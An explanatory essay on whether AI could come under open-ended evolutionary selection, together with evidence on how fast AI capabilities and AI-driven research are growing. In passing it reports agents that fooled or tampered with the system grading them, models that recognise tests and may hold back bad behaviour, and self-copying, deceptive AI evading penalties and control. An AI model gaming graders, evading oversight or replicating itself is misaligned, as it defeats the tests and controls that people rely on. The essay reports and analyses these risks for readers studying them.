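The authors warn of a new "major transition" in evolution, a term that Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith introduced for the few events that changed how living things store and pass on information. They regard humans as the product of one such transition. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes these changes in information from transitions that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection, as happened when single cells combined into animals. Szathmáry fears that evolvable AI could replace or dominate humans, but a transition could also join humans and AI. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between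 Cooperation and Convergence* describes a possible future in which people provide reproduction and energy while AI handles information. The researchers call this idea speculative, and it would not necessarily leave people in control either.

### Who sets the fitness test?

Tierra is a simulated ecosystem in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. No breeder scores them. A program succeeds if it leaves more copies than its neighbours, so its fitness depends on what the other programs are doing. Over many generations, Tierra has produced parasites that exploit other programs, parasites of those parasites, and arms races between them. This is good evidence that blind selection works on software and can favour selfish behaviour. But Tierra's programs run in a sealed environment and are far simpler than a language model.

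The individuals in the Darwin Gödel Machine are coding agents. The system picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests that version on programming tasks. Because the agents write code, a better agent may also be better at producing the next improvement. Müller and colleagues see systems like this as moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people still set the test, since an agent's chance of leaving descendants depends largely on its scores on SWE-bench and Polyglot, two sets of coding problems.

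Boudry is right that people set the test. The machine has automated variation, which ordinary breeding leaves to chance, but people still control selection. The test they set may or may not measure what they want.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare three ways a population can adjust after its environment changes. In Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed at birth and the population adapts only as better-suited individuals leave more offspring. This can take arbitrarily long if such individuals are rare at first. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed evolution, individuals generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest and Darwinian evolution the slowest. In the most favourable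 case, the benefit of generating n variants grows roughly as 2 log n, so going from 10 variants to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

If the test rewards the wrong behaviour, however, more variants only produce that behaviour sooner, while scores keep improving. Agents can also exploit a test without any evolution. In the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face breach, much of the activity of about 1,200 agents went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Anyone who bred agents based on those grades would have selected for the wrong behaviour.

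### When selection favours helpful AI

Hendrycks expects people to have little to offer an advanced AI. In Lo and Zhao's model of coevolution, selection can favour AI that helps people, as long as the AI needs something from them.

Copies of a model share the same weights and often the same data centres, so one failure can disable many of them at once. Helping people uses resources that a copy could have spent on replication. But if people restore the helpful copies first after a failure, helping gives a copy some protection against being lost permanently.

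Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. In a normal year, self-directed copies double and helpful copies grow by half. One year in ten, a failure destroys every copy, and people restore only the helpful ones. If a share f of each generation is helpful, the long-run growth rate of the lineage is

0.9 × ln(2 − 0.5f) + 0.1 × ln(f)

The first failure wipes out a lineage with no helpful copies. A lineage in which all copies are helpful grows by about 44% a year on average, but growth is highest, at about 55%, when 40% of copies are helpful. Selection therefore favours a mixture, even though no copy cares about people or plans for a failure.

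This advantage disappears if people also mistakenly restore more than about 31% of the self-directed copies, or if the AI can restore itself that often. Lineages with no helpful copies then do best. Lo and Zhao show that their fuller model has similar thresholds. They also find that people may stop checking which systems deserve help, because each person who checks bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit. This is a standard reason for giving such a job to a public body.

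In the model, penalties work only within a certain range. If they are too weak, self-directed behaviour remains advantageous, but if they are too strong and the testing is imperfect, AI lineages do better by evading the test than by complying. Any alignment the penalties achieve may fade once the controls end. Nobody has measured these thresholds for real systems, but the results suggest that regulators should improve their tests before raising penalties.

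### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry condensed the essay on the PNAS paper into a letter to the journal, titled *Domesticated, not feral*. The main disagreement is over what counts as losing control of selection.

Müller and colleagues wrote that the development of open-weight models looks more like ecology than breeding, because users, hobbyists and competitors all help decide which versions spread. A company may select its model for docility, but others may then select it for virality or for evading filters. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, even with many breeders. Thousands of farmers and dog owners with different tastes produced traditional crops and breeds, and he argues that such variety among breeders makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type. If criminals breed AI for crime, he says, the harm comes from the criminals' aims.

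The distinction matters less to the victims than to the choice of remedy, since a court can punish a criminal but not a process. Breeders with different tastes may still share some aims. Spammers, for example, may sell different things, but they all want messages that get through the filters, so their separate choices favor the same trait.

In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) published *Reply to Boudry*, which begins with the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration. The principle holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, the three researchers want policy to address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

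Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution can also do harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots. Boudry accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may need a different rule. But while precaution can justify acting before anyone knows how near a danger is, it is not evidence that the danger is near.

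The reply also says that people will only be able to judge complex AI by its behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry answers that dog breeders worked for millennia without knowing anything about genes. The comparison is limited because AI models, unlike dogs, can increasingly tell when someone is testing them and could save bad behaviour for later.

They disagree about deception too. Müller and colleagues think that deceptive AI could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire the means to replicate. Boudry thinks that language models produce deceptive text because they learned from human writing, and that a deployed model's future spread does not depend on whether its deception works. That last claim seems too strong, because if users prefer a model that flatters them, its developer has a reason to base the next version on it, regardless of any goals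 the model has.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to test whether a system contains a working evolutionary loop. Regulators would check whether the system can replicate on its own, whether its memories, code or other traits persist in its copies, what makes the copies vary, what selects among them, and what access the system has to the outside world. Under the proposal, developers would keep records of each system's lineage and be able to revoke every variant, and no agent could obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision.

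This is the most practical contribution to the exchange, because an inspector could start work with it. But it gives no numbers for its thresholds, such as how many generations a trait must persist before a set of agents counts as a lineage.

### How near is uncontrolled evolution?

All sides agree that uncontrolled replication would be dangerous. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but thinks some will probably get loose one day anyway, by accident or on purpose.

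They disagree about how bad that would be. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without catastrophe, and points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Müller and colleagues reply that an efficient replicator would eventually divert resources that people need to survive. The comparison with computer viruses is reassuring only if defenders can adapt as quickly as the agents.

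Müller and colleagues also differ with Boudry on how soon AI systems could evolve this way. Müller and colleagues cite findings that current AI systems can copy themselves, sometimes without being told to, though they acknowledge that this is not yet a result of evolution. Boudry argues that selfish drives would take thousands or millions of generations of blind selection to appear. That figure comes from biology, where useful variations arise by chance, and it may be too high for agents that can redesign themselves or borrow code. An escaped agent would also start with every skill its developers had given it.

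One important piece of evidence that could narrow the disagreement would be a group of agents that kept copying themselves outside anyone's control, found their own computing power and survived attempts to remove them. Neither side has pointed to such a group. To show that the agents were evolving, investigators would also need to find inherited differences among the copies that explained which ones lasted. The lineage records that Rana and Singh propose would help with this, at least for agents that were originally under a company's control.

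If domestication is working, the traits that developers try to remove from commercial models should become rarer from one version to the next. Boudry cites rising scores on alignment tests as a sign that it is. But a model that has learned to recognise the tests would also score well, so evidence from real use or from the models' internal workings would be more convincing.

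## How quickly have AI capabilities grown since 2020?

AI has improved quickly by almost every measure since 2020, but estimates of the yearly rate differ severalfold depending on which tasks and years researchers choose.

### Computation, money and better algorithms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that training compute for the most advanced models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Cost rose more slowly than compute largely because newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar.

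Algorithms have improved too. Epoch estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

Multiplying the two gives the growth of effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient, effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. Multiplying the low ends of both ranges gives 7-fold growth, and multiplying the high ends gives 26-fold.

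These estimates mostly describe the years before companies turned to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Companies train them heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Reasoning models also use much more compute while answering, so training compute now leaves out part of the compute used to get a good result.

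### How METR measures a time horizon

Inputs don't show what a model can do. Test scores do, but it is hard to tell what a score of 70% means outside the test. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, therefore proposed expressing AI capability in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR assembles tasks that a program can mark automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
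2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. The AI model attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run programs and other tools. Reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated.
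4. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
5. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The time a task takes a human is a useful measure of AI capability because it strongly predicts which tasks a model will fail. METR's post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that this is because AI agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out each one.

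The curve in step 4 can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

A logistic curve gives a model's chance of success on a task as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, put its 50% horizon at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, which makes b about 0.58. On this curve, the model would succeed at 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks.

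A model with a horizon of almost five hours fails more than a quarter of tasks that take a person one hour. Many uses of AI need far higher reliability, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take around 300 very different tasks at each length, and if even 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would appear to fall short of 99%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks rather than the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

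### From two seconds to 16 hours

The longest time horizons have grown almost 30,000-fold since 2019:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
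| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 (date of METR's estimate) | at least 16 hours | |

The figures from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026. METR corrected a statistical mistake in its method that March, so the later estimates are not strictly comparable with these figures.

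Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the figure for Opus 4.6 and advises against taking it literally. The interval is wide because METR had too few tasks hard enough for the model to fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, so the other 26 lengths are estimates. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the enlarged set as already "nearly saturated", and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The entry for Mythos Preview is therefore a lower limit. The model's true horizon could be 20 hours or 60, and METR could not tell which from these tasks.

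On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new set of much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But most of the human completion times in METR's new set are estimates, so the longest time horizons now depend largely on judgements about how long a person would need.

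### How fast the horizon doubles

If the horizon doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year. Applied to METR's figures, this gives:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to late 2025 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 to late 2025 | 130.8 days (107–161) | 6.9 times (4.8–10.6) |
| 2024 to late 2025 | 88.6 days | 17 times |

METR gives no interval for the 196.5-day doubling time. For the almost identical doubling time of 195.8 days in version 1.0 of the tasks, the interval was 162 to 223 days, or growth of 3.1 to 4.8 times a year. Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months from the November 2026 update, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

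How long institutions have depends heavily on which growth rate holds. The horizon must double about seven times to get from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours. From May 2026, that would take until early 2030 at the rate since 2019, late 2028 at the rate since 2023, and early 2028 at the rate since 2024. These dates could be wrong even if the trend continues, because year-long projects usually involve several people, while METR's tasks are all self-contained.

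The measured rate of growth also depends on which tasks are used. When METR moved from version 1.0 to 1.1, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

METR's time-horizon curve assumes that each doubling in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. This makes it much easier for a model to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude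 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so progress in those years probably looked faster than it was.

However, growth has been fast even without counting the earlier, easier gains. The time horizon rose from 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released less than a year later. Even the low end of the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 is a fivefold increase.

Errors in the human completion times affect the estimates for individual models more than the trend. METR leaves out people's failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting them raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis,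 because an error that changes all the task times by the same proportion moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, since those tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon covers a narrow set of skills. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more by combining many benchmarks into one score, which also lets researchers compare models that have no benchmarks in common.

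Epoch describes the statistical idea behind such an index in its work on a similar one for mathematics. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty *b* and a steepness *a*, which is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A computer then finds the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit all the results at once. If a weak model and a strong one took different tests, the results of a third model that took both can be used to compare them.

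The ECI's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130, and GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150. In a statistical model of this kind, each extra point multiplies the odds of answering a given question correctly by a fixed amount, but the step from 150 to 160 may not matter as much to the world as the step from 140 to 150. The index is better for ranking models than for measuring how much more useful one is than another.

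Epoch AI fitted one line to the best non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another to the best reasoning models since September 2024. The first rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. In September 2024 the reasoning line was almost 5 points above the other, which is about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. If that trend had continued, the best models would have reached about 144 by June 2026, roughly the level Gemini 2.5 Pro reached in March 2025.

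That month's best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, very close to the 162 that the reasoning line gives for its release date. Progress may have sped up since then. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a November 2026 METR study suggesting that AI may be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

Abilities also reach small models quickly. Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 31B scored 142.4 on the index in April 2026, close to the 142.7 that put OpenAI's o1 in the lead 16 months earlier. A regulator that controls access to the largest models may therefore have little more than a year before a model with similar abilities can run on a single powerful computer.

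### The speed-up of 2024

Two straight lines almost always fit a set of points better than one, so the two ECI trends do not by themselves prove that progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a stricter test on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine learning problems.

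Epoch's researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly those of the next six months. They then added one more result to the early part and repeated the check. A curve that is too flexible does badly on this test because it fits noise in the early data.

On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions, with a one-off jump between them and two to three times faster progress afterwards. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well, so the data cannot show whether progress moved to a new steady rate in 2024 or has been accelerating since. This matters for forecasts because some of those curves soon rise far above a straight line.

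WeirdML V2 scores showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted them best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this test and cannot use outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in their reinforcement learning. The test also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed.

The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This makes such tasks easy to use in reinforcement learning, and Epoch warns that the speed-up may be smaller for work that is harder to check.

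### Ordinary work

Even small error rates add up in long tasks. An agent that gets each of 50 steps right 98% of the time, and never corrects its mistakes, gets all 50 right only 36% of the time.

Most jobs are also messier than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and an automatic check. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole. METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take people who are new to them. An employee who already knows the project would often be faster, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what that employee does in a day.

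The November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at this kind of work. Newsroom America reports that METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. There are too few such tasks to measure a doubling time.

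Epoch had a similar result when it tried six models on real work from its own office. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap between AI performance on tests and on real work is enormous. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how their models handle tasks inside the companies, he estimates that the models' 80% time horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on their ECI scores and METR's chart are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

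The comparison is less damaging than it looks. The longer figures are extrapolations using the ECI, not METR measurements. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to impossible requests. If a quarter of the tasks that employees hand over are impossible, no model will reach 80% at any task length.

Whether the gap is growing matters more for the question of pace. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. If that continued, institutions would have more time than the time horizon suggests, but four months of data from one company are not enough to establish a trend.

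## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

AI does part of the research that leads to new AI models, so better models could do more of that research and produce the next models sooner. If this effect is strong, forecasts that extrapolate from past progress predict future systems too late and overestimate how much time institutions have.

Even if each generation of AI speeds up research on the next, progress may not accelerate, because new ideas also get harder to find. Suppose a generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. If each step is also 1.2 times as hard as the last, the next generations take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. If each step is 1.5 times as hard, every generation takes 12 months. If difficulty grows faster than that, each generation takes longer than the last, even though AI's contribution to research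 keeps growing.

Other inputs can slow the loop too. Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power, and a three-week test still takes three weeks even if AI wrote the code in a minute. Companies may also run short of useful training data.

### From faster coding to faster progress

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors added eight times as much code per day to its software as in 2021–2024. Research output may have grown by less, because coding is only part of a researcher's work. If a researcher codes for 20 hours of a 40-hour week, and AI makes coding eight times as fast, the same work takes 22.5 hours, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time at all, the researcher would be only twice as fast.

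Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, thinks the true gain is larger because people work differently when code is cheap. They try experiments that they would once have skipped. If researchers always needed code and other work in the same proportion, their code output could at most have doubled, and it rose eightfold. Kwa therefore uses a standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas production function, which gives

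researcher uplift = M^β

where M is the increase in code output and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is 2.8.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt models progress in software (better algorithms and training methods) as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour becomes 2.8 times as productive and compute stays the same, software progress is 1.8 times as fast. Models also improve because companies train them with more compute. If half of all progress came from larger training runs, and these grow no faster than before, the overall pace rises to (1 + 1.8)/2, or 1.4 times the old pace.

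| Stage | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Code output per person | 8 |
| Researcher's total output | 2.8 |
| Software progress | 1.8 |
| Overall progress in capabilities | 1.4 |

The first number may be inflated, because AI tends to write longer code. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa corrects for the middle of that range, assumes that AI speeds up important code less than trivial code, and gets a researcher uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. His overall estimate, which counts only AI's help with code, is 2.5.

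### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of AI speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's method. METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

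METR's access had limits. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

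For its main published estimate, METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the growth of AECI scores since October 2025 with their growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
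| Judgement of most of the team, using all the evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made in one year the progress that used to take nearly two. But the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mainly from different assumptions about how hard the tasks are, and Brinsa reports that most of these fit the data about equally well. A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

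The unreleased models made a difference. From the public ones alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the internal models don't fit that account, and that adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors.)

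A faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause. The speed-up Epoch AI found in 2024, for example, seems to have come from reasoning models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

METR guesses that by October 2026, AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, this would mean that without AI it would have moved at roughly 1.2 times its old speed. METR calls the guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

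So far AI mostly helps people do research. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's estimate to how much AI must have sped up research labour. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. If AI has roughly doubled the pace of overall progress while training compute has kept to its old trend, software progress must be about two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra puts the labour speed-up needed today at perhaps ten times.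 This would mean each researcher doing ten days' work every day, which is a bigger gain than having ten times as many researchers, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

Kwa's July estimate of researcher uplift is much lower. Part of the gap may be due to real growth between the two estimates. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter. Kwa's estimate also leaves out help with work other than coding. Alternatively, METR's estimate of the overall pace may be too high. Cotra's figure would then be too high as well, because a small change in the overall pace greatly changes the labour speed-up it implies.

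### Research tasks and research judgement

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has described how AI is speeding up its own research. It published its account in September 2026, as Kahn reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that faster progress was creating new dangers and called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown by AI companies.

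The time researchers save by handing whole tasks to an AI agent depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and briefing the agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the person has to redo every failure from scratch, an agent that succeeds 25% of the time cuts the person's average time per task to 2.75 hours, a speed-up of 1.09 times. At a success rate of 50% the speed-up is 1.5 times, and at 80% it is about 2.7 times. Doubling the success rate can turn an agent that is barely worth using into a clearly useful one. Researchers may gain more than this if they can build on failed attempts or run several agents at once.

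Research also takes judgement, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running. According to Kwa, Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was mostly speeding up engineering work, not research judgement.

Better judgement would ease the shortage of compute, because a lab that learns as much from fewer experiments is in much the same position as one that has bought more chips. In Greenblatt's formula, getting twice as much out of the same experimental compute would make software progress about 1.4 times as fast, even with no gain in labour.

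Researchers need judgement to choose goals as well as experiments. In an essay on AI that builds its own successors, Anthropic writes that Claude still has large gaps when choosing goals. A new employee might fix a broken button on request, and a more experienced one might work out why a network slows down, but the most senior staff decide which problems the team should take on.

### Why surveys report larger gains

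People who use AI at work usually say it helps them much more than experiments show. In an experiment in early 2025, METR randomly assigned software developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had actually made them about 20% slower.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment with better models in a larger trial that began in August 2025, but more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would underestimate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. METR still thought the data suggested that newer models had begun to speed developers up.

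In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot shows a large gain in less than a year, but it covers only one task and does not measure how much faster either group was than people without AI.

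In its May survey, METR (2026) asked people separate questions about the speed and the value of their work. Anthropic's staff have answered similar questions, most recently in informal Slack polls where they voted with emoji.

| Evidence | What it compares | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| METR experiment, early 2025 | Speed with AI and without | About 20% slower |
| METR pilot, November 2026 | Speed with Fable 5 and with Opus 4.6 | 1.8 times |
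| METR survey, 2026 | Value of work with AI and without | 1.4 to 2 times (median answers) |
| The same survey | Speed with AI and without | 3 times (median) |
| Anthropic survey, March 2026 | Output with AI and without | 4 times (median) |
| Anthropic polls, October 2026 | Speed at one's own work with the best internal model | 12 times (average) |

Much of the difference comes from asking about different things. Someone who finishes a job in one hour instead of ten is ten times as fast, but gains no value if the job was only worth an hour of effort. Kwa gives examples from METR, where people now do things they would not have done by hand, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check or building web pages to watch their agents work.

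People are also poor judges of their own speed, as the 2025 experiment showed. METR (2026) cited this problem when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, and METR also criticised how Anthropic framed the questions.

By Cotra's reasoning, labour must speed up about tenfold to double the overall pace, so even an accurate answer of 12 would not mean that Anthropic's models improve 12 times as fast. The Slack polls therefore fit METR's estimate quite well, but they are too rough to confirm it.

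### Reasons for doubt

Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

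In METR's favour, it kept control of its methods and conclusions and was free to say where a redaction mattered. Readers know what kind of evidence is missing. Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the question, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report, which would at least let a public body judge whether METR interpreted that evidence reasonably.

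AECI has a more basic weakness. It measures performance on well-specified tasks, and those scores could rise faster without a matching gain in open-ended work. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, and a slow period before late 2025 could make the later rise look steeper than it was. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the findings significant even though it is unclear how far they apply to complex real-world work. That seems right, since much AI research consists of well-specified tasks, such as making a training program run faster. AI can therefore speed up AI research before it is good at most other jobs.

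Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the 80% guess. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use compute to test ideas. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has good reason to buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that counting this extra compute separately cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

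In Greenblatt's formula, if labour becomes four times as productive and experimental compute stays the same, software progress is 2.1 times as fast. If compute also quadruples, progress is four times as fast, and labour alone accounts for just over a third of the gain. One could still credit AI with the whole increase by arguing that the company would not have bought the extra compute otherwise. The distinction matters to regulators because limits on experimental compute would slow the loop only if the loop depends on that compute.

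Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year, but the details are redacted. Cotra argues that AI would have to help more and more even to keep progress at twice its former speed, because ideas become harder to find while the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate. If AI's help levelled off, progress would slow again. METR's report still led several forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner.

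### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary plan for managing severe risks, has a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. According to Cotra, under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic reaches this threshold only if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI automating that research.

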